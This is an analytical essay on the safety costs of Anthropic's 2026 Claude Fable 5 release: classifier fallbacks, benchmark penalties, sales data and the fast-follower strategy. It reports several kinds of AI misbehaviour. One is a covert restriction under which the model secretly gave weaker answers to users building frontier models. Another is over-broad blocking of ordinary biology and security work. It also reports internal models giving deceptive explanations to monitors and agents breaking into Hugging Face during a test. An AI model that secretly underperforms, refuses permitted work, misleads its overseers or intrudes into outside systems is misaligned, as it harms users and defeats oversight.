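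Anthropic had held back an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, in April because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it only to selected organisations that defend networks or maintain critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Early in June the programme grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

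On June 9, Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, went only to approved users, starting with the Glasswing partners. Anthropic charged the same for both: $10 for a million input tokens and $50 for a million output tokens. Mythos Preview had cost more than twice as much.

### How the fallback worked

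Classifiers screened each request to Fable 5. When they flagged one, the user saw a notice and got an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model). API customers got a refusal unless they had turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8, according to the newsletter article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

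Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in less than 5 percent of sessions, averaged across all users. But the company had blocked almost all biology, so a biologist might have encountered a fallback in nearly every session. The figure also leaves out people who gave up on the model or never tried it.

Anthropic knew the biology classifier was too broad. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. The company accepted a higher performance tax to get a lower time-to-deployment tax. The development tax also rose, because in the month before launch Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards.

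Businesses also had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, even if they used the model through another company's cloud. Anthropic promised not to train models on this data, and said it needed the records to catch new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. Individual subscribers already had a retention period, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, so the change affected business customers. A hospital or law firm that can't leave client data with a supplier might have to rule out Fable, even if its staff would never have triggered a classifier.

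### What the safeguards did to test scores

The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, first letting Opus 4.8 answer the questions that Fable's safeguards blocked, and then counting every blocked question as a failure.

| Test | With Opus 4.8 as fallback | Blocked questions count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (a broad set of business tasks) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

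The Vals Index hardly moved because few of its tasks come near a forbidden subject. On GPQA Diamond, Fable fell from second place to 94th. If Opus 4.8 got about as many of the blocked questions right as Fable got of the others, the share of questions blocked was:

(93.18 − 55.56) ÷ 93.18 = 40%

The safeguards would have made almost no difference to a bank using Fable for financial analysis, but a chemistry department using the API without the fallback would have lost two answers in five. With the fallback on, the department would hardly have noticed, because Opus 4.8 is also very good at exam questions.

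The fallback helps less with long tasks, where the gap between the two models is wider. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of such tasks, the safeguards intervened in about 35 percent of cases, often halfway through. On the tasks that Fable completed alone, it passed 22.8 percent, compared with 15.8 percent for Opus 4.8 and 23.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Where Opus took over, the pass rate was 17.6 percent. Across all tasks, Fable scored 22.0 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0, so including the blocked tasks doubled Fable's deficit from 1 point to 2. (These figures don't fit together exactly. With 35 percent of tasks at the lower pass rate, Fable's overall score would be 21 percent.)

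None of these tests compares Fable with the same model minus its safeguards, because outside testers didn't have access to Mythos 5. Anthropic has published two such comparisons for later versions. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents. *Claude Fable 5.2*, also from Anthropic, reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 on a scientific version of the test. The performance tax was therefore about 5 points on one test and less than 1 on the other, or slightly more if Mythos's remaining safeguards also lowered its scores. Fable 5.1 still beat GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model that summer, by 18 points on the first test.

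The data retention rule also hindered testing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its official evaluation because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the test's secret questions.

### The hidden restriction

Anthropic disclosed a further restriction only on page 13 of Fable 5's system card, the 319-page safety document published with the model. If a user seemed to want help building frontier language models, Fable would deliberately give a weaker answer without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

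Critics objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. By the evening after the launch, Anthropic had apologised and promised that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests about biology did.

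*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes Anthropic's explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can cover a narrower range of requests and produce few false positives. Anthropic's critics had won a visible safeguard, but it would probably block more requests. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible version.

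Secrecy seems to have caused most of the anger. The open restrictions on biology and cybersecurity affected far more people than the hidden one but drew far milder complaints in the first days. Lambert objected, in part, that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice can't be trusted for any work.

But some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, argued that concentrating these abilities in one company slows down science. Willison, a software developer, welcomed the change but still wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Most of these people do AI research or build AI tools, so the restriction affected their own work. Their reaction is therefore a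 poor guide to what an ordinary business would accept.

### Complaints about the open restrictions

The day after the launch, a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got an answer from Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic fixed that example within days. But most of the blocking that professional biologists encountered was deliberate. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so a vaccine researcher's request can look much like a weapon builder's, and Anthropic preferred to block both.

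Security teams had a similar problem, which David Bianco of Cisco's security research group calls a "safety penalty" (Bianco, 2026, *The safety penalty*). He complains that each refusal sends an analyst back to doing the work by hand, possibly in the middle of an attack, while the attackers use models that don't refuse. He thinks the penalty was worth accepting a few months earlier, when the leading models were far ahead of the open-weight ones, but that defenders now get less and less in return.

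Amazon researchers found a way to get Claude Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities, and the US government responded with an export order that led Anthropic to suspend the model on June 12. Anthropic restored it on July 1 with a stricter classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, the work most of the company's business customers pay for.

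By Anthropic's account, the stricter classifier prevented little harm. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Fable had written code to exploit a flaw in only one case, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had set Fable's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, so that a partial jailbreak would unlock only those. Amazon's technique unlocked only requests within this "safety margin". The stricter classifier therefore raised the performance tax on customers and reduced marginal risk only slightly, but without it Fable might not have come back on sale so soon.

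Users who complained didn't necessarily leave. Osmani, a software engineer, called the guardrails "real friction" and the cost high, but thought Fable was the best tool available for hard problems.

### What buyers did

Businesses bought less of Fable than its test scores would suggest. In July, it accounted for 6 percent of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of their spending on its models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched that month, accounted for 25 percent of the tokens they bought from OpenAI and 23 percent of the spending. Fable's share of spending was still about 11 percent in late August, Hammond (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026) described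 the share as stalled, though it assumed Fable was still making a lot of money. If the same share applied to all of Anthropic's sales, which were running at $65 billion a year in July, Fable would have brought in about $7 billion a year.

Most of the businesses that passed over Fable seem to have stayed with Anthropic. In July, businesses spent three and a half times as much on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5, according to Ramp figures quoted by Willison (2026). The share of American businesses paying Anthropic for any product kept rising through Fable's launch, suspension and return. The table combines Ramp's monthly reports: *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) for June, *Cracks in the AI Thesis* for July, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* for August and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* for September. The May figures follow from the changes Ramp reported for June.

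| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 41.0% | 39.6% | Fable not yet on sale |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | Fable 5 launched, then suspended |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | Fable 5 returns; GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 launch |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | Anthropic loosens Fable's biology safeguards |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% | Fable 5.1 on sale |

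The table starts in May because The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* reported April shares about 7 points lower for both companies. That jump looks more like a change in Ramp's method than a sudden gain in customers for both. The table also doesn't measure how much a business uses each company's products, so a business that moved most of its work to OpenAI but kept one Claude subscription would still count as Anthropic's customer.

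Spending also held up. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose 38 percent, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, although growth dipped in June. The cloud company Vercel runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to many models. Anthropic accounted for 65.1 percent of spending on the gateway in July and 30 percent of the tokens, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. Its share of spending there had been above 60 percent every month since December.

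*Quantitative Analysis*, a personal web page that tracked OpenRouter's traffic in June, gives a gloomier account. Anthropic's share rose from 19.1 percent in the week before Fable's launch to 20.7 percent in the launch week, then fell to about 17.6 percent in each of the next two weeks. The page attributes the drop mainly to the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which came out on June 16.

Some of the loss might have happened anyway, because Chinese models had been gaining on OpenRouter since March, according to Asplund in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. The page also lists the GLM models' share in early June as zero, although its own daily figures imply nearly 2 percent. OpenRouter's figures also leave out direct sales, as Tunguz notes in *Model release exhaustion*. The timing is more informative, because Anthropic's share rose in the week when customers could buy Fable with its safeguards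 and fell when they couldn't buy it at all.

### Why Fable sold less than expected

Price is the best-supported explanation. Fable cost about twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Ramp concluded that Fable's price had reached the limit of what businesses would pay. Analysts and investors told Hammond much the same, adding that older models could handle most business work. In August, the share of tokens tracked by Ramp that went to top models from both companies, including Opus, Fable and Sol, fell from 53 to 45 percent as some employers made cheaper models the default. Fable was too small a part of that group for its safeguards to explain the fall.

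Customers also couldn't count on access to Fable. After the suspension of nearly three weeks, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it. Anthropic, short of computing power, intended to remove Fable from their plans altogether, but postponed the date more than once. OpenAI meanwhile loosened its own usage limits, and on July 12 Willison (2026) judged that OpenAI was winning users "simply due to the uncertainty" over access to Fable. Willison (2026) reported in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that Anthropic relented within a week and made Fable a permanent part of its more expensive plans from July 20.

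The fallbacks themselves can account for only a small part of the shortfall. Suppose that 5 percent of Fable's use had moved to other models because of them. Without the fallbacks, its share of Anthropic's tokens would have been:

6% ÷ 0.95 = 6.3%

That is still far below Sol's 25 percent of OpenAI's tokens. The real loss was probably larger, since the July classifier flagged more requests and some customers will have left after a few bad experiences. But it would have to be many times larger to explain most of the gap.

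The data retention rule may have done more damage, because it could exclude whole companies. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told Hammond that it had hampered adoption. Hammond's article attributes the rule to the Trump administration, but Anthropic announced it as its own policy. Forrester links the 30-day period to a voluntary framework in a White House order. Whoever was responsible, customers had to accept the rule to buy Fable. Nobody has published a count of the businesses that avoided Fable because of it.

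### What Opus 5 and later models changed

On July 24, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 at half Fable's price. Within a month, businesses were spending more on it than on Fable. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 removed several causes of complaint. It had no data retention requirement, fewer cybersecurity fallbacks and no fallbacks for biology or chemistry. It also scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and cost an average of $2.03 per task, while Fable cost $2.75.

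The price and the safeguards changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to Opus 5's success. But the model does show another way to lower the performance tax. Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training and judged it less dangerous than Fable in biology, so it needed less filtering. Customers gave up a little for this, since Opus 5 is worse at recalling facts and more likely to make them up.

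Anthropic then loosened Fable's safeguards. On August 7, it cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent, mostly by letting through everyday health and school questions. Fable 5.1 followed in September with about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions in Claude Code. Anthropic also cut the cost of typical work by about 25 percent and let eligible businesses avoid data retention. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), these changes suggested that a release now had to address customers' concerns as well as offer a more intelligent model.

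Fable 5.2, which came out on November 9, had another 60 percent fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40 percent fewer in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If these reductions compound, the shares of blocks remaining are:

cybersecurity: 0.40 × 0.40 = 16%

biology: 0.15 × 0.60 = 9%

The results are rough because Anthropic measured the reductions on different sets of products. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as 5.1's. However, part of the earlier fall in cybersecurity blocks came from a policy change that let Fable 5.1 users search for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 had blocked. This change made the model more useful to defenders without requiring a more accurate classifier.

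The price also fell to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still presents the safeguards as the reason Anthropic can sell the model to everyone. Requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits and most biology research still go to Opus models, unless the user qualifies for Mythos through one of Anthropic's verification programmes.

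It isn't clear yet whether the looser safeguards have won customers back. In October, Ramp's customers spent 0.5 percent more on Anthropic's tokens than in September and 2.1 percent more on OpenAI's, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). Those totals cover every model the two companies sell, and the average price of a token had fallen 21 percent in a month, so Fable's sales could have risen or fallen.

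## How close to the leading model a safer developer should stay

Anthropic could sell Fable 5 with heavy safeguards partly because its underlying model was so strong. But a new leading model gives every rival something to catch up with, and a company that worries about very capable AI may not want to hasten its development. It could instead become a fast follower, staying close behind the best model.

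### Four positions

A fast follower needs a model good enough to sell, because sales pay for chips and researchers. It also needs a strong model to study and enough standing in the industry that other companies copy its safeguards. None of this requires being first. In late 2025, for example, most of OpenRouter's traffic went to models well below the best one.

Following the leading developers is also cheaper than being one of them. Developers now train models on practice tasks, called environments, that score each attempt automatically. The newsletter Interconnects reports that a few leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments and data, and that companies close behind them, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. A safer developer that followed could spend the savings on its safeguards.

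A developer that stays behind the leader would give up some of the best-paid work, though. Interconnects describes a market in which a task becomes very cheap once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. By the time a follower can do one of those tasks, the leader has already signed up customers.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues for leading. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices spread because they attract staff and customers. When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. Amodei thinks this works best for the leading company, but concedes that it also works for companies that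 are behind, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz takes these concessions as an argument against leading. If a company can raise standards from second place, leading mostly adds to the race towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's own standards far too low, so spreading them does little to make up for a faster race. Job candidates have a reason to praise whatever their new employer is proud of, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about safety.

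A third option is to train models at the frontier, keep the best one for research and sell the second best. The fourth is not to compete at all. If Karnofsky is right, not competing would barely slow progress, and people who leave the field lose most of their influence over how companies train and release models.

| Position | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Most influence, and quality to spare for safeguards | Gives every rival a new target |
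| Follow closely | Sales and near-frontier research at lower cost | Still puts pressure on the leader |
| Sell only the second-best model | Research on the strongest models | The best model earns nothing from customers and can still cause harm inside the company |
| Don't compete | Adds nothing to the race | No sales and little influence |

### Turning a tax into a delay

A developer following the leader has to know how far its safeguards set it back. If they raise computing costs, we can express the setback in days of delay, because the cost of a given level of performance falls every year as chips, software and training methods improve.

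Suppose the cost falls by a factor g each year. If g is 10, work that costs $1 today will cost 10 cents in a year. A safeguard with a tax T multiplies the cost by 1 + T. The safer model becomes as cheap as the unprotected one is today after t years, when:

g^t = 1 + T

Solving for t gives:

t = ln(1 + T) ÷ ln(g)

For the 23.7 percent tax of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, with g at 10, the delay is:

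ln(1.237) ÷ ln(10) = 0.213 ÷ 2.303 = 0.092 years, or 34 days

A tax of 100 percent is worth about 3.6 months.

The value of g is uncertain. Anthropic's own models allow a rough check. Fable 5 went on sale on June 9, 2026, and cost $2.75 per task on the Artificial Analysis index. Opus 5 came out 45 days later, scored a point higher and cost $2.03. If costs kept falling at that rate for a year:

(2.75 ÷ 2.03)^(365 ÷ 45) ≈ 12

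That is close to 10, but it comes from one pair of products over six weeks. The price per token halved over the same period, which would make g about 280. Prices also include the profit the company chooses to take. The table therefore shows the delay for a wide range of values of g.

| Tax on computing costs | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 days | 2 days | 1 day |
| 10% | 32 days | 15 days | 9 days |
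| 23.7% | 71 days | 34 days | 20 days |
| 100% | 230 days | 110 days | 65 days |

Faster progress makes the delay shorter, but it also makes each day of delay more expensive, because rivals improve more in that day.

Against rivals that pay a tax too, the relative tax sets the delay. With a tax of 23.7 percent against a rival's 10 percent, it is:

ln(1.237 ÷ 1.10) ÷ ln(10) = 0.051 years, or 19 days

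The formula doesn't cover refusals, and neither does Leike's conversion of lost quality into computing power. If a safeguard lowers the best score a model can reach at any price, the developer needs a better model, and cheaper chips won't be enough. The formula also leaves out fixed costs, such as the cost of protecting the model's weights from theft.

The formula also leaves out time spent on testing before release, but a developer can add it. Testing time now matters more than the extra computing. Anthropic's newer classifiers have a tax of roughly 1 percent, equivalent to a delay of about two days, while a month of extra testing delays the launch by a month.

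### How far behind the others are

Whether 34 days is a lot depends on how close the competition is. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, has measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from when a public closed model first scored at least as well to when the open-weight model's developer published its weights. All the scores come from one fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index, because the company often changes its tests.

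HeadTopics' Japanese summary of the analysis (2026) gives the latest results. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because no one had released a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out.

The table compares this with other estimates. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives several based on the group's own index of general ability. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports one by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, based on how long a task models can complete. The two cybersecurity estimates come from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also published by Epoch AI.

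| What the estimate covers | Date | Gap between open-weight and closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| General ability (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

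The two cybersecurity estimates use different tests and models, so they don't show that the gap grew between July and October. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models.

The true gaps may be larger than most of these figures, because developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to benchmarks whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was 95 days behind at release by Raschka's method. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought its benchmark scores overstated its ability and guessed it was about six months behind.

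The amount of progress made in a month also varies. Mowshowitz wrote in July that Chinese models were fewer months behind than before but that "the months are denser now." In May, according to Epoch AI, the four-month gap was about as large as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A developer at the frontier can afford a fairly large tax and still match the best open-weight model on performance for a given computing cost. If g is 10, a 93-day lead is worth:

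10^(93 ÷ 365) − 1 = 80%

Fable 5's lead over other closed models is much smaller. GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a point of it on the Artificial Analysis index and went on sale less than two months later. An alignment tax of 34 days would use up more than half of that lead.

A follower has less room because it starts from behind. To have something to sell, it has to stay ahead of open-weight models that cost far less. Suppose its tax is worth 34 days and it spends 30 days longer than the leader on testing. With the best open-weight model 93 days behind the leader, the follower's underlying model can be at most this far behind:

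93 − 34 − 30 = 29 days

If the follower cut its tax to 1 percent, it could be 61 days behind. But on the day Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the gap was only 64 days, so a follower with the higher tax could not have lagged at all. These limits are also generous, because many customers would choose a slightly worse open model if it were much cheaper.

The longer gap in cybersecurity may give a follower less room than it seems to, because a developer that blocks most difficult security work, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, can't sell much of that lead.

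### What Anthropic told people

On December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score among the models Raschka tracks. Some early supporters say the company had told them it would not take the lead.

Amodei described something like the fast-follower position on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. He said Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build models far bigger than other companies', but should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art."

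At first, the company largely behaved that way. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and released it to customers only when other public models had nearly caught up. In an online discussion after Anthropic published its views on safety in March 2023, one reader recalled an employee explaining that the company wanted to be near the front so that its research stayed relevant, but not in the lead, so that it didn't speed up the race.

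Some people took this for a firm policy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away from a conversation with Amodei believing that the company had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier. A critic of the company later reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, another early investor, had the same impression. The writer Gwern Branwen, who spoke to Amodei in late October 2022, remembers a more detailed plan, in which Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for someone else to raise the standard before catching up.

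Anthropic seems to have told other investors something different. A leaked pitch deck predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." Branwen has suggested that both accounts could be true if a company had unreleased models so strong that newcomers gave up, but sold only its second best. Others doubt that anyone would invest billions of dollars on those terms.

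The disagreement became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and presented it as better than its competitors. Critics argued that Anthropic was misleading people, either by advancing the frontier after letting them think it wouldn't or by exaggerating how good the model was. Defenders replied that on most tests Claude 3 was barely ahead of GPT-4, which was about a year old by then, and that it was behind a newer version of GPT-4.

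Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, said the company had never committed to staying behind the leading model. Hubinger remembered Anthropic wanting to think carefully about when to release models and to advance their abilities for the sake of safety research. Hubinger thought people believed there was a promise because of honest miscommunication, which grew as they repeated it. Other employees told a critic that staying behind might have been a priority for a time, but never an explicit policy. Another participant said a different employee had described the idea as widespread inside Anthropic in 2022. Hubinger knew of that account and disputed the description.

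Even some critics accept that Anthropic never made the promise publicly. But a rumour can't have misled Moskovitz and Branwen, since both spoke to Amodei directly. Most likely, Amodei described a real intention, his listeners took it as a promise, and the company later changed its plans without saying so. That would still be a serious failing, because the impression probably helped Anthropic recruit people and raise money.

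A developer that wants others to rely on it staying behind the leading model has to put that policy in writing. The policy should specify how ability will be measured, how far behind the developer will stay, whether unreleased models count, and what would justify changing the policy.

### A close follower still pushes the leader

A leading developer can't easily spend three more months on safety if a rival is one month behind. The rival has this effect even if it never overtakes the leader.

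Anthropic may have sped up its competitors before it sold anything. In the March 2023 discussion, one participant said that news of Claude's abilities had reached OpenAI's staff, and guessed there was about a 30 percent chance that OpenAI built ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration. Another participant replied that a model competitors only hear about adds less to a race than one with public demonstrations, and much less than one on general sale. OpenAI also made its own decision to release ChatGPT. Amodei said in 2023 that Anthropic hadn't caused the acceleration that began in late 2022.

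More recent followers have put pressure on the leaders to weaken their safeguards as well as to move faster. Mowshowitz writes that whenever a strong Chinese model appears, some people argue that American companies should remove their classifiers because similar abilities are available anyway. Kimi K3 prompted such arguments even though it was several months behind.

A safer follower might have the opposite influence on safeguards, because its product would show that a company can keep them and stay close to the frontier. It would still threaten the leader's sales. Staying further back could reduce that threat, but the follower would lose revenue and influence, and the open-weight models limit how far back it can go.

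### Following while investors expect growth

A safer developer can only stay behind the leading model if another developer stays ahead. If the leader makes less progress than expected, the safer developer's next model may be the best in the world, and it will then have to hold the model back or take the lead.

Holding it back would be expensive for a company of Anthropic's size. Suppose a better model would raise sales by 10 percent. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in $16.8 billion, a month's delay would cost:

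$16.8 billion ÷ 3 × 0.10 = $560 million

Founders who own a company outright can choose to lose money by staying behind the leading model, but this is harder once they have raised billions from investors who expect growth. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after it raised $81.3 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Its filing describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and presents this as a possible competitive advantage. A company that sells shares on that basis will find it difficult to tell shareholders that it prefers second place.

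The day before, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement saying "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." Its signers object that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, while racing to achieve it first. They also accuse the company of undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its interests. The organisers cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate.

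At least 80 prominent people had signed the petition by November 18, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark, who said that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public but are "pedal to the metal" in private. Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National.

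The signers don't agree on an alternative. Some want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up. A few also have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded the rival developer xAI. But the change to the pause commitment and the language in the filing are both documented.

Much of the dispute is about whether to count marginal or total risk. Anthropic defends itself in terms of marginal risk, the difference its presence makes in an industry that would exist anyway. The statement is about total risk, and a company could be safer than all its rivals and still be dangerous.

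Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic, wrote that its employees understand the dangers of AI but are "locked in a race to get there first," Fortune reported in September 2026. By his account, they believe that no rival would act as responsibly. Any company that believes this has a reason to lead, and the reason gets stronger as the technology becomes more dangerous.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the whole industry should slow down, because AI has begun to speed up its own development. He wants companies and governments to coordinate the slowdown so that nobody has to sacrifice a commercial advantage. A coordinated slowdown would remove much of the pressure on a follower, but the proposal suggests that he doesn't expect one company to hold back very far alone.

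### Whether safety research needs the best model

Anthropic's original reason for building large models was that some problems appear only in them. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described an example in July 2023. Hubinger's team needed a model capable of deceiving people because they wanted to train a version of Claude to deceive its users and then check whether standard training removed the deception.

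Abilities can also appear suddenly. One reader of Anthropic's 2023 statement pointed to the company's own finding that models got almost every three-digit addition wrong until a slight increase in size raised their accuracy to about 80 percent. If a dangerous ability appeared as abruptly, researchers with a slightly weaker model might not anticipate it. The same reader thought this was reason to stop building larger models until someone could predict such jumps, since whoever trains the next larger model is the first to take the risk.

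A developer behind the leader probably has models good enough for most safety research today. Amodei says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight." He thinks an extra year or two to study them would greatly reduce the danger. If researchers have that much left to learn from existing models, they need time more than a stronger model. Outside researchers can do some of this work on open-weight models, without adding a competitor to the market.

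The newest problems are an exception. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises Axios interviews from November 2026 with more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at the two companies. The most advanced internal systems reportedly give deceptive explanations of their reasoning to satisfy the people who monitor them. Many employees doubt that such models are safe to release, and some want the companies to stop training new ones. Someone who studied only public models might miss the worst of this behaviour.

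Both companies therefore keep their strongest models internal and sell weaker ones, at least for now, which is close to the plan Branwen remembers from 2022. They do this because the strongest models are hard to control, and employees are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may hold back releases even when this is costly. Anthropic also delayed pre-training a recent model to strengthen its security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

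An unreleased model can harm outsiders. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July, and Axios linked the break-in to unreleased models. An unreleased model can also speed up the AI race, because its developer can use it to build the next model. Claude reportedly wrote more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic added in September.

Raschka and Epoch AI measure gaps only between public models, so a company could look like a follower on their charts while leading the field with models it hasn't released. To avoid adding to the race, it would have to limit the models it trains and uses internally as well as the ones it sells.

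## What to do when a rival spends less on safety

A developer that stays close to the frontier will eventually compete with a company that tests for a few weeks less or sells its model without a classifier. Spending less to match that company protects sales, but if both keep cutting to match each other, they can end up with weaker safeguards and no more customers than before.

### Why two careful companies might both cut corners

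Suppose companies A and B each have a new model ready and must decide whether to spend three months testing it. The market is worth $20 billion in profit. They split it equally if both test or if both skip the tests. If only one skips, it launches first and takes $14 billion. Each company that skips also costs A and B an expected $2 billion each, because an accident with one model would bring lawsuits, restrictions and public distrust for the whole industry. The table gives each company's result in billions of dollars.

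| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 12 |
| **A skips** | A 12, B 4 | A 6, B 6 |

Company A earns $2 billion more by skipping safety work, whatever company B does. The same is true for B, so both skip it and earn $6 billion when they could have earned $10 billion. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. These figures leave out harm to people outside the companies, so society loses more than the companies do.

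If A could promise to test on condition that B does too, both would be better off, but only if B also fears accidents. If B thinks accidents won't happen, it expects 10 whether both test or both skip, so it has no reason to make a deal. Karnofsky thinks the AI industry is closer to this second case, and that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity.

### Racing to the precipice

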